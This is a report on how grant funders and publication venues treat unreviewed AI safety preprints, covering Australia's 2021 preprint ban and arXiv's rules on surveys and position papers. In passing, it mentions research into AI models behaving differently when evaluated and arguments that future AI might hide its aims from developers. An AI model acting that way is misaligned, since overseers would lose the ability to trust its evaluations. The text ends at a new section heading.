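# How funders and venues treat unreviewed AI safety research and preprints

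## How AI safety research is published and where review status matters

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how developers and governments might prevent it. Much of it reaches readers without peer review, in which independent researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some researchers post preprints, which are complete papers put online before or without peer review. Others publish company reports through their employers or post their results on internet forums. Research that no journal or conference has reviewed is called unreviewed output. Funders have to decide what it is worth when an applicant cites it, lists it among past achievements or delivers it at the end of a grant. Journals, conferences and preprint servers have to decide whether to host it. Their rules range from banning preprints to requiring them.

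### The forms of publication

In journal review, the oldest procedure, an editor reads the manuscript and may reject it without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). Otherwise, independent reviewers judge whether the methods support the claims and whether the result is new enough to publish, and authors usually revise the paper before the editor accepts it. The main machine-learning journals take submissions year-round, as NeurIPS (2026) noted in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track*.

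Computer scientists, unlike most academics, publish mainly at conferences, so a conference paper in machine learning has much of the standing of a journal article in biology or economics. The conference recruits reviewers, who check papers for soundness, clarity, significance and originality on a fixed timetable.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one theme, attached to a conference. According to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting. The organisers of each workshop then choose the papers, usually after a shorter review than the main conference's, and they often welcome unfinished work. Many workshops are "non-archival", meaning that they publish no formal proceedings and leave authors free to submit the same work elsewhere. It is not settled whether workshop papers count as peer-reviewed,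 so a funder whose rule depends on that term needs to define it.

Moderators at preprint servers check that a submission is on topic and of an accepted type, but they do not assess whether its results are right.

A developer's own staff decide what is released in a company technical report. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts before release. He recalled that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances and had little to do with rigour. He also said the process shaped which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never be cleared. This is one person's account of one company, but an employer deciding whether it wants a result made public is applying a different test from a reviewer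 deciding whether the result holds.

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It often contains the only public account of the model's safety evaluations, which are tests of the risks the model poses. Outside organisations sometimes run some of these tests, but the developer writes and releases the document. Such documents normally get no peer review. At a workshop of The Unjournal (2026), an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, David Manheim proposed fast peer review for technical reports and for model cards, which are similar to system cards.

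Forum posts appear mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Posts there don't need a reviewer's approval, but the Alignment Forum does screen its members. According to Transformer, people who want to join must first earn existing members' trust, mainly by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Readers criticize posts in the comments after publication, often within hours and sometimes in more detail than a conference review.

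### Review at a large conference

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, publishes its procedure in full. Authors submit an anonymised paper with at most nine pages of main text, plus references, any appendices and a checklist on reproducibility and ethics. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists several grounds for desk rejection, including revealing the authors' identities, breaking the formatting rules and having the same work under review at another archival venue. An existing preprint under the authors' names does not count against a submission, but reviewers must not search for it.

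Reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers assign them, leaving out recent colleagues and co-authors of the people under review. Each reviewer writes an assessment, marks the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where a 3 means they are "fairly confident" but have not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. NeurIPS does not require them to read supplementary material. Reviewers often disagree, and acceptance means that a few informed readers found the paper sound and worth attention, not that anyone reran the experiments.

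An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviewing for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a pilot in which area chairs write a first verdict before the authors reply. The area chair tells the authors that the paper is heading for acceptance, that it is heading for rejection unless the reviewers have badly misread it, or, most often, which objections they must answer. Authors may respond with up to 10,000 characters per review. They can include new results but cannot upload a revised paper. Reviewers and the area chair discuss the reply with the authors for a week, then among themselves for another week. The area chair then writes a final assessment and settles the decision with a more senior colleague.

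The *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026) scheduled reviewing to start on 29 May, authors to reply between 22 and 27 July, and decisions to go out on 24 September. The same calendar applies to the main track. Review therefore takes almost four months, not counting time spent waiting for the annual deadline or resubmitting after a rejection. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track rejected most papers that year, accepting 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%.

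NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to decide whether to make the reviews public. If they keep them private, a funder may be unable to tell the rejected preprint from one that was never reviewed.

### Moderation at arXiv

Most machine-learning preprints appear on arXiv, which began as a server for physicists. It now holds nearly 3 million papers and receives about 24,000 submissions a month, Physics Today reported. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject look over each submission. If it seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the server posts it, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job. A moderator who sees a problem can move the paper to another category or question whether it is scholarly work.

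In *Moderating principles* (2022), a moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language wrote that the main duty is to confirm that a submission meets the minimum standards of a scholarly article and belongs in the section, and that there is "essentially" no quality control. arXiv does let moderators decline papers that lack originality or significance. According to Data & Society, a research institute, an experienced moderator can tell at a glance when an author has not engaged with a field's literature, the standard example being a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong. This catches outsiders, but a competent author's paper with a flawed experiment will normally go through.

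Moderation is also much faster. Even when moderators or staff put a submission on hold, they usually resolve the hold within 48 hours, according to arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*.

arXiv has tightened its checks in response to an influx of machine-written and fraudulent papers. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, and an institutional email address is no longer enough. Authors who leave clear signs that they never checked a language model's output, such as invented references, face a one-year ban, according to 404 Media. Neither measure involves assessing a paper's findings, but under a 2025 rule covered by The Decoder, computer scientists must show that surveys and position papers (papers that mainly argue for a view rather than report new results)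 have already passed peer review.

### Why so much safety work stays unreviewed

Safety researchers most readily cite speed as their reason for publishing without peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. A developer may replace a model before reviewers finish assessing a study of its behaviour. Some researchers also expect human-level AI within a few years and begrudge spending any time on writing papers.

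The wait for review explains why researchers post early, but not why some never submit, since NeurIPS allows authors to do both. Lin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 77% of computer-science preprints on arXiv ended up in peer-reviewed venues, though that figure predates the surge in AI preprints after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Incentives matter more for work that is never reviewed. A university researcher needs accepted papers for a doctorate, a job or tenure. Staff at an AI company or at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research answer to managers and donors, who can judge their work directly. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give him three reasons for avoiding machine-learning venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they do not know how to write such papers,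 and they are busy and nobody wants to do it.

Some work also has no obvious venue. A conceptual argument about how future systems might deceive their developers contains no experiment, and a system card covering many tests of one model will not fit into nine pages. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, wrote in *An alignment journal coming soon* that they were starting it because existing venues underserve foundational alignment research. NeurIPS fills part of this gap with a track for evaluations and datasets, where a paper can be accepted for auditing or stress-testing existing tests. But authors who submit an evaluation tool there must normally release working code, which companies may be unwilling to do.

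Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest look at how researchers themselves weigh these things. For *Everyone Else Does It*, they interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, seven of them PhD students, for about an hour each. Five posted all their papers as preprints, two had never posted one, and the rest fell in between. The numbers below show how many participants raised each point.

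| Point raised | Participants (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Preprints make work more visible | 13 |
| Peer review is poor in quality or too strict | 11 |
| Preprints lack quality control | 10 |
| Posting preprints is a norm of the field | 9 |
| Peer review takes too long | 7 |
| Preprints earn too little formal recognition | 5 |

More participants complained about the quality or strictness of review than about its slowness. One participant, who works on AI and law, said that reviewers in each field tend to send him to the other field's venues, so he turned to arXiv and his own blog. Participants who were enthusiastic about preprints did not necessarily trust them. Eight participants thought that neither preprints nor published papers were better by default, and a professor with more than 30 years' experience said there was a lot of "garbage" on arXiv.

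The sample is small and leans towards PhD students, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects people with strong opinions on the subject. They also recruited almost entirely within universities and did not seek out safety researchers. The interviews are good evidence of researchers' motives in the wider field, but they reveal less about company or nonprofit employees, who are not seeking tenure.

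### Where review status enters a grant decision

A funder can take review status into account at four points.

1. Eligibility. Before anyone assesses the science, staff check an application against the funder's formal rules. If one of those rules concerns preprints, a breach can remove the whole application, however good the project is.
2. Sources cited in the proposal. Applicants cite earlier work to show that a problem is real and that their method could succeed. The funder may admit any source, ask applicants to label preprints as such, or refuse them. Refusal costs most where the newest results exist only as preprints.
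3. The applicant's track record, meaning the past work by which a funder judges whether someone can deliver. A grant panel, the group of assessors who score applications, may count only reviewed papers, give preprints less weight, or read the work and form its own view.
4. Outputs reported after the grant. The funder may insist on a reviewed publication, accept a preprint or a public report as the finished product, or require grantees to post a preprint.

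A funder can sensibly be stricter about preprints cited as sources than about those listed in an applicant's track record. When an applicant cites a preprint as a source, the panel needs to know whether its claims are true, and peer review offers some help with that. In a track record, a preprint shows that the applicant can carry a project through to a complete paper, which assessors can see without waiting for peer review. This matters most for early-career applicants, because their best work is often their latest and may still be under review.

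Interview participants gave conflicting accounts of how panels treat preprints in practice. The five who complained of too little recognition said that tenure committees and grant reviewers often disregard preprints. Another participant, an assistant professor, recommended that early-career researchers post them because they help with grants and fellowships. Both accounts can be right if funders differ in how they treat preprints.

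People take three positions on how funders and venues should treat unreviewed work. Some would exclude it, because assessors rarely have the time or expertise to check it themselves and peer review at least holds every applicant to a common minimum standard. Others would judge each preprint or forum post by its evidence and arguments. Still others would set up new journals and evaluation schemes to review work that existing venues miss or reach too late.

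## Excluding preprints from grant applications: the Australian ban of 2021

In September 2020, the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency that funds university research, barred preprints from every part of a grant application. In August 2021, it emerged that the ARC had ruled 32 applications ineligible for breaking the rule. All 32 were in physics and related fields, not AI safety, but physicists share new results as preprints much as machine-learning researchers do. The ARC dropped the ban after about a month of protest, and an appeals committee later cleared all 32 applicants.

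### The case for a ban

Assessors' lack of time and expertise matters most in large grant schemes. Times Higher Education reported that the ARC's Discovery Projects scheme typically attracted about 3,000 applications a round. In its *Detailed Assessor Handbook* (2026), the ARC still reminds specialist reviewers that panel members using their reports may not be experts in the application's field. If a proposal relies on a preprint, the panel has to check the work itself or take the applicant's word for it. An applicant could win public money for a project based on a striking result before anyone noticed it was wrong.

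A ban also stops applicants from padding their publication lists with half-finished drafts, which anyone can post as preprints. Matthew Bailes, a professor and former ARC fellow, told Research Professional News that he understood the rule as an attempt to prevent this "stacking", though he thought most applicants were open about which papers were unpublished. Before September 2020, the ARC barred preprints only from an applicant's list of research outputs, so applicants could still discuss them in the project description. The wider ban covered the project description too.

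The ban can also be defended as equal treatment. Researchers in some fields post every paper as soon as it is finished, while those in other fields wait for a journal. If panels count preprints, the first group has more to show for the same amount of work. The ARC told the Australian Senate that it wanted "to ensure consistency and fairness across all disciplines and all applications", according to Campus Morning Mail's *ARC answers on its pre-press citation stuff-up*. A flat ban also spares panels from deciding which preprints to trust, a judgement that may favour well-known authors.

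When the disqualifications became public, an ARC spokesperson made a second argument from fairness, telling Times Higher Education that ruling out these applications "provides fairness to all researchers who act in accordance with the eligibility criteria". Some applicants had presumably read the rule and left out preprints that would have helped them, and waiving it for everyone else would have put them at a disadvantage. This is a reason to enforce any existing rule, so it does not show that the preprint rule was a good one.

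In 2017 the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology had also opposed allowing preprints in applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Buck Opposition to Preprints in NIH Grant Applications*. The NIH decided to accept them that March. It also said it had never restricted what applicants could cite in the reference section of a research plan, The Scientist's *Do Preprints Belong in Grant Applications* reported. NIH applicants had therefore always been free to cite preprints, which the ARC's 2020 rule prohibited.

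### From the announcement to the appeals

The rule was a single sentence in the instructions for listing research outputs: "Preprint publications should not be included in any part of the application form." One disqualified researcher told Research Professional News that they had read it but thought it covered only that list, especially as the form asked for "all relevant publications" in the project description. Another had trouble finding out what the ARC meant by a preprint. A separate document, the *ARC Open Access Policy* (2017), defined it as the original version of a manuscript as submitted to a journal "or other publication".

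The ARC maintained that it had given fair notice because the rule was in the grant guidelines, in the application form and twice in the instructions to applicants, Campus Morning Mail reported in *ARC sticks to its rule on funding application*. It had also explained the change at a webinar attended by research-office staff from all 42 universities. But it had consulted nobody outside the agency beforehand. It told the Senate it had received no widespread feedback at the time, whereas the vice-chancellor of the Australian National University said the university had complained and been told the matter was "set in stone". Sue Thomas, the ARC's chief executive, told senators she had thought it a small issue and that "we were not consulting universities on every mortal thing in 2020", according to Campus Morning Mail's *ARC on application controversy*.

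The rule took effect in two schemes whose results came out in August 2021. Future Fellowships pay mid-career researchers about A$1 million over four years, and Discovery Early Career Researcher Awards pay more than A$400,000 over three. The ARC ruled out 17 applications for the fellowships and 15 for the early-career awards, worth A$22.0 million in total, according to figures that Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator and former academic, obtained through a Senate order. She asked the Auditor-General to investigate, but he declined, citing the ARC's response and the appeals process among his reasons. The Australian National Audit Office (2021) published her letter and his reply in *Australian Research Council’s administration of funding application processes*.

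The ARC told the Senate that it had checked for preprints only in applications where peer reviewers had raised a possible breach. Research Professional News reported that a single assessor had flagged all 32, which would explain why they were all in physics or a related field. The appeals showed that most of the 32 had not ranked high enough for funding, although Times Higher Education had earlier understood that the ARC was checking only highly ranked proposals.

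The ban drew quick objections. On 24 August, learned societies in physics, astronomy, chemistry, mathematics and statistics wrote to Thomas that they knew of no consultation with their members. The Royal Australian Chemical Institute published their letter as *Concerns about new ARC no preprint rule* (2021). Around 700 people signed a separate open letter from researchers. The Group of Eight, which represents Australia's leading research universities, called the ban out of step with practice abroad, and Australia's medical research council announced that it would allow preprints in its own applications.

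On 14 September the ARC relented and allowed applicants to include preprints anywhere in an application, provided they labelled them. Assessors would judge how much each was worth. Lattanzio (2021) forwarded the full announcement to fellow astronomers in *Adjustments to the ARC’s position on preprints*. The new rule covered future rounds and three schemes still open for applications, but not rounds that had already closed, so the 32 stayed disqualified. Thousands of people awaiting decisions on other grants also faced the old rule, although the ARC later told Research Professional News that preprints were no longer an eligibility issue in those rounds either.

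The 32 had to rely on appeals, which looked unlikely to succeed. The appeals committee considered only whether the ARC had followed its procedures, and it had upheld just seven of 64 appeals between mid-2018 and mid-2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Flawed preprints ban ‘not grounds for appeal’* (2021). In December, however, the ARC announced that the committee had upheld all 28 appeals and extended the ruling to the four applicants who had not appealed. Six of the 32 had ranked high enough for funding and received a total of A$2.9 million, Times Higher Education reported. The ARC also exempted all 32 from its limit on how many times a researcher may apply, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Outcome in the ARC pre-print shambles*. One applicant had already left academia by then. In Research Professional News's *Anger at the Australian Research Council is growing*, they said they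 had spent five or six weeks working 60 hours a week on the application.

Six awards from 32 applications is about the normal result for these schemes. The usual success rates were 15% for the fellowships and 20% for the early-career awards, which would give between five and six awards. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that physicists who cited preprints were covering for weak proposals.

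### Does the fairness argument hold up?

The ARC's rule barred applicants from citing preprints, even as sources, and a single breach disqualified the whole application.

The risk that applicants will pad their publication lists is a poor reason to ban citations of preprints, because panels credit applicants for their own papers, not for citing another group's. Unchecked evidence is a more serious concern, since a project built on a false result will probably fail. But deleting the reference doesn't stop the applicant from designing the project around that result, and it removes the panel's one sign that the premise is unreviewed. Labelling preprints in the reference list warns the panel without hiding the source.

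The citation ban also forced applicants to choose between the ARC's rule and ordinary research ethics. An astronomer whose application cited papers posted barely a month before the deadline told Times Higher Education, "If I had not cited these preprints, I would have been committing plagiarism." According to Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council reviews preprints situation*, the Australian Academy of Science argued that ignoring preprints would be a worse failing than citing them, since the applicant would not be using everything known in the field. The rule was harder on astronomers, who had to leave out the newest work, than on researchers in fields with few preprints, who could comply without changing anything.

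The penalty is even harder to defend as fair. The ARC looked only at applications that reviewers had flagged, so an application's outcome depended partly on who reviewed it. Research Professional News learned of researchers who had linked to preprints and were not disqualified, although their applications ranked too low for funding. Campus Morning Mail asked whether anyone whose breach went unnoticed had won a grant, and the ARC's answers to the Senate did not settle the question. Sven Rogge, president of the Australian Institute of Physics, argued that biology applications would have been "equally invalid" under consistent enforcement.

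The ARC could have enforced the ban more evenly by scanning every reference list on submission, but it would have needed a clearer definition of what was banned. A program can find the word "arXiv" in a reference, but that does not show whether the paper is an unreviewed draft or a copy of an accepted article. Bailes knew of an applicant who lost out over two of their own papers that a journal had already accepted. Rogge said that some of the other offending documents were government reports or technical specifications that nobody had meant to submit for peer review. Administrators therefore needed scientific judgement to apply the ban, although a flat ban is supposed to make that unnecessary.

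Even an evenly enforced ban would not need such a severe penalty. The ARC could have told assessors to disregard the reference, or given applicants a few days to remove it. By the time it ruled the applications out, reviewers had already spent time assessing them, which the Australian Society of Plant Scientists called an avoidable waste. A harsh penalty deters people only if they know what is forbidden, and some of these applicants had misunderstood the rule or missed it altogether.

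The narrower ban that the ARC used before September 2020 is easier to defend. Excluding preprints from the list of research outputs directly addresses padding and still lets applicants credit their sources. Times Higher Education reported that university research offices understood that version well. It is still hard on early-career researchers, but a funder could reduce the harm by letting applicants list preprints under a separate heading.

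### A safety-evaluation proposal under the old and new rules

Suppose a university team applies to Discovery Projects for funding to study whether AI models behave differently in safety evaluations than in ordinary use. The first report of the effect is another group's preprint, still under review at a conference. The team also cites a company's technical report on arXiv, a system card on a developer's website and the arXiv version of a conference paper. It wants to list its own pilot study, also a preprint, among its research outputs.

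The researchers' *Open Letter to Professor Sue Thomas* quoted the same ban from the Discovery Projects rules for 2022, although the ARC dropped the ban before announcing that round's results. The table compares the ban, as the ARC enforced it in the two fellowship schemes, with the current rules. The entries for company documents are inferences from the ARC's definitions and the physics cases, because no AI grant application tested them.

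| Source | Under the ban | Under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Another group's preprint, under review | Breach, fatal if noticed | Allowed with a label |
| Accepted paper, cited from arXiv | Arguably not a preprint, but risky | Allowed, with a label if cited as a preprint |
| Company report on arXiv | Arguably not a preprint, but risky | Allowed with a label |
| System card on a company's website | Probably not a preprint | Not expressly barred, but unclear whether it needs a label |
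| The team's own preprint, listed as an output | Breach, fatal if noticed | Allowed with a label |

Under the ban, the team's application could have been rejected for citing a paper that a conference had already accepted. Citing the system card would probably have been allowed, because its developer never submitted it to a journal or put it on a preprint server, even though it may have had no independent checking. A rule meant to keep out untested claims would have treated a company's own account more leniently than a peer-reviewed paper. The team could have avoided the risk by removing every arXiv reference, but it would then have had to present another group's discovery without credit. The panel would also have had to judge whether the project was new without seeing the closest earlier work.

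The replacement rule is still in force. In its *Discovery Projects Instructions to Applicants* for funding starting in 2026, the ARC allows preprints and "comparable resources" in any part of an application. Applicants add the words "PREPRINT OR COMPARABLE" after the entry in the reference list, with a link or other identifier and, where applicable, a version number or date of access. The version matters because authors can revise a preprint after an applicant has cited it. In its assessor handbook of May 2026, the ARC confirms that citing or listing preprints does not make an application ineligible and tells assessors to consider the merit of the work.

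It is unclear whether the system card counts as a preprint or comparable resource. The ARC defines this as a scholarly output that its authors have uploaded to a recognised public archive or repository. Its examples include arXiv, GitHub, and university and government repositories, but not company websites. The list is open-ended, so an assessor could accept the system card as comparable or decide that it is not a scholarly output. The team would be wise to label it anyway and to state in the text that the developer wrote it.

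The ARC's handbook is also unclear about whether assessors may open these sources. In one part, the ARC tells them to rely solely on the application, including the publications and preprints it references, and not to follow hyperlinks. In another, it says they may open links to evaluate the quality and relevance of cited work. One assessor might therefore read the system card while another thinks this is forbidden. Applicants can reduce this problem by putting the essential facts in the project description, such as which models the developer tested, how large the effect was and whether anyone outside the company took part.

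The ARC also tells assessors not to seek additional information from any source. If another group has tried and failed to reproduce the preprint's main result, an assessor who does not already know this is not supposed to search for it. The current rule therefore only partly addresses the concern that panels cannot check every source. It works best when at least one assessor knows the field, which the ARC tries to arrange by matching applications to the expertise that reviewers list in their profiles.

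## Requiring peer review before a paper may be posted: arXiv's rule for surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that computer scientists would have to get surveys and position papers through peer review before posting them. A survey, or review article, summarises existing research on a topic. The Australian ban had punished researchers for citing preprints but had not stopped them from posting preprints. Under arXiv's rule, an unreviewed survey or position paper may never appear on the server. Much writing about AI risk takes one of these forms.

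### What authors have to show

arXiv will consider a survey or position paper for its computer science category only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it, according to *Attention Authors*, its announcement of the rule. Authors must include documentation of the review, and 404 Media reported that arXiv will probably reject papers submitted without it. A paper still under review at a conference doesn't qualify, and a workshop acceptance is doubtful proof because workshop review is lighter. Even after a journal accepts a paper, arXiv reserves the right to decline it.

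arXiv presented this as a change of practice and not of policy. Surveys and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content types, The Decoder explained, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. The list, in *Policies for specific content types*, consists of articles, theses, conference proceedings, books and book chapters, lecture notes, translations and comments on other papers. It leaves one opening, since a book or chapter may review current work instead of presenting new results. For most authors, though, the practical change is large. Moderators could once let a good survey through within days of its completion, and now its authors must first wait for a journal or conference.

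Ordinary research papers are exempt from the rule, including those on the social effects of technology. 404 Media at first suggested that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer-science paper still under review, but later corrected its story.

### Volume, volunteers and language models

arXiv's main argument is that its moderators cannot keep up. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, put submissions at 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a record. Submissions took eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two. They rose fastest in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, more than sixfold in those two years, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, gave the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole.

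arXiv's moderators are volunteers with other jobs, and their number does not automatically grow when authors write faster. Surveys used to be rare and of high quality, but by late 2025 arXiv was receiving hundreds a month, many of which it described as "little more than annotated bibliographies". It said language models had made all papers easier to write, especially those without new results. An experimental paper still needs an experiment, real or fabricated, but a language model can write a passable summary of a literature in minutes.

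arXiv receives hundreds of surveys a month, but even a thousand would have been less than 5% of its submissions in September 2024. The case for singling them out therefore depends on how much work each one takes to moderate. A moderator can often see at a glance that a research paper is off topic or amateurish, but has to read a fluent survey closely and know the field to tell whether it adds anything to the papers it summarises. Conference and journal reviewers already do that, so arXiv can rely on their verdict and leave its moderators free for new research.

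The rule may also be fairer than the practice it replaced. Moderators used to admit surveys when the topic was of academic interest and they knew the author's work. An unknown author can now show an acceptance letter instead of relying on a moderator to recognise their name.

It is hard to tell how well the rule has worked. Total submissions kept climbing after arXiv introduced it, but surveys and position papers were never most of the total, so the increase is weak evidence about them. A count of those papers before and after October 2025, or of the hours moderators spent on them, would be better evidence.

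### Delay, newcomers and doubtful cases

The rule can delay papers considerably, since conference review takes months and often ends in rejection. A survey of a fast-moving subject can be out of date by the time a conference accepts it, and a position paper on a pending law can appear after the vote. arXiv can reply that the flood of submissions was already delaying other authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in October 2026 that low-quality submissions could hold up good papers for "days or weeks", according to Gault. Under the rule, a fairly small group of authors waits months so that a much larger group may wait less. That could be a reasonable trade, but arXiv would need to know how much moderating time it saves.

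Early-career researchers probably lose the most. A well-known professor can post an unreviewed essay on a personal website and expect colleagues to read it. A doctoral student relies more on arXiv for readers, and may need a public paper to cite in a grant or job application before any conference has decided. The old discretionary system did not help students much either if it favoured familiar names, but the new rule helps them only after a paper is accepted, when they wanted it to be seen earlier.

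The line between paper types is also unclear. arXiv's list of content types defines neither surveys nor position papers, and many papers mix several kinds of work. Authors might review 80 studies, propose a new way to classify them and test the classification on two models. One moderator could call this a survey and another a research article. arXiv's assurance about studies of technology's social effects settles one group of doubtful cases, but only for papers that report research. Authors can appeal a decision, but the outcome is final and arXiv gives no feedback, so they may never learn which part of the paper led to the decision.

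An unclear boundary also gives authors a reason to attach a small experiment to a paper that is really an argument. The experiment would add little to the paper and would not help the moderators. A year after the rule, arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. The rule may not have caused this, since language models also make small studies easier to produce. Even so, screening out papers without new results leaves many weak ones.

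### Which safety papers the rule reaches

Experimental safety research is largely unaffected. The university team in the Australian example could still post its pilot study of how models behave in safety evaluations, because the study reports new results. If the team wrote a survey of published work on the question, it would have to get the survey accepted through peer review before posting it. The following cases are inferred from arXiv's wording, not from papers it has refused.

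A paper that argues, with no experiment or proof, that future AI systems might hide their aims from their developers looks like a position paper. If it also included a mathematical model and a proof about that model, it would have a much better claim to being a research article. Peer review has some value for a purely verbal argument, since a reviewer can spot a missing premise or an old argument presented as new. But the authors must find a venue willing to review it, which is one of the problems the Alignment Journal's founders set out to fix.

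Research agendas set out open problems and argue that researchers should work on them, often after surveying what others have tried. They resemble position papers, and they may also count as "proposals for future research", which arXiv lists among the types of submission it typically does not accept in any subject. A longer, more technical agenda is easier to defend as an article, but a short list of questions with reasons for pursuing them could be rejected under either category.

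In AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control the technology, the rule separates evidence from advocacy. A paper that measures whether developers keep their published safety commitments is ordinary research. If it argues that governments should license developers, it is a position paper, and a moderator might even consider it an opinion piece, another type that arXiv typically rejects. Many governance papers present some evidence and then a long list of recommendations. Researchers could post the evidence on arXiv and publish the recommendations elsewhere, but readers would then have to find two documents.

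A company's technical report with new test results should count as research, even if the company wrote it partly to reassure customers. An independent critique that disputes the company's reasoning without new tests might count as a position paper. arXiv accepts comments on papers it already hosts, and these need not be complete papers, so the critic could submit one if the company's report is on arXiv. arXiv rarely accepts comments on reports that are only on a company's website.

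If arXiv refused a safety paper, the missing peer review may not have been the reason. Moderators can also decline a paper for its tone or because it needs major revision, among other reasons, and they do not give feedback on submissions. Unless arXiv told the authors that the paper was refused for lack of peer review, they could only guess. One refusal also would not show that moderators treat safety work differently from other computer science. arXiv attributed the rule to concerns about volume and quality, not subject matter.

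The rule also changes what a funder can infer from an arXiv link. A computer-science survey or position paper posted since the announcement has probably passed peer review, while a research paper may still have had none. A funder that treats everything on arXiv as unreviewed will therefore undervalue some papers. One that accepts preprints only from arXiv will miss unreviewed risk arguments and research agendas.

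### Other places to post

University repositories are one alternative to arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's rule by inviting the university's computer scientists to deposit their surveys and position papers. It gives each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets others cite and find the paper even if its web address changes. However, only Stanford scholars can use the service, and many safety researchers work at nonprofits with no such repository.

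SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, accepts a wider range of papers. Its *Moderation Policy* allows reviews, essays and critiques as well as original research, at any stage of publication. Moderators look at papers before they appear and expect to post them within three days, depending on volume. A governance proposal that engages with existing research would fit there more easily than a technical agenda. Governance researchers also use SSRN, a preprint server popular in law and economics. The Alignment Journal's rules make an exception for kinds of paper that repositories refuse.

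Submitting a paper to a different arXiv category is less promising. The October rule applies only to computer science, but moderators can move a paper to the category where they think it belongs. arXiv has also said that other categories may adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in machine-written surveys and position papers.

These alternatives keep a paper public and citable, which is enough for many grant applications. The Australian Research Council, for instance, counts university repositories among its recognised archives. But the alternatives are worse than arXiv at reaching readers. arXiv announces new papers in each category, so a safety paper posted there reaches machine-learning researchers who were not looking for it. LessWrong has an audience for alignment research, but most of its readers are already interested in the subject.

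### Later restrictions on all authors

In 2026 arXiv added further restrictions that also apply to research papers. The first, introduced on 21 January, requires newcomers to find an established author to endorse them. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt, according to Jones (2026), who reported on the change for *Science*. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council at the time, told her the rule was mainly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish. Endorsers vouch that a person belongs in the field and that the paper suits the category, but they need not check the results. A university email address used to be enough for most academics, so the change probably matters most to newcomers at universities. Independent safety researchers without such an address often needed an endorser already.

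Since 11 February, arXiv has required papers to be in English or to include a full English translation. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. Wijers called the decision "not a 100% comfortable" one, but said moderators had trouble judging papers in other languages. Authors may use machine translation if it is faithful to the original, according to Slator, which covers the translation industry.

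In May, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The Next Web called it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. Dietterich's reason, quoted by 404 Media, was that if authors plainly did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Signs of unchecked output include invented references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and its reminder to fill a table with real data.

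Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers and that readers can report any that get through. He said arXiv normally holds all the authors responsible, unless someone was listed without consent. After the year is up, authors can ask for reinstatement, but in some cases arXiv will require peer review for their ordinary research, as it does for surveys and position papers, until they have submitted about three peer-reviewed papers.

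The ban is easiest to apply to careless authors. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. An author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks that every reference exists could still submit a worthless paper. Sigurðsson acknowledged that detection tools soon go out of date, as language models improve and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

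On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Submitters may also have no more than three papers under consideration at once, a limit that dates from 2024, according to The Insider. Moderators had previously curbed unusually prolific submitters case by case, but AI tools have made it harder to judge how many papers a person could plausibly write. The 40,363 submissions in September also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

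Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators spend time on them too. A safety researcher who submits a research agenda to see whether moderators will accept it therefore risks wasting half of that month's allowance. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to upload, and a safety organisation with several researchers could do the same, but someone working alone could not. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

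Boboris described the new limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

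## Accepting preprints: public funders, conferences and journals

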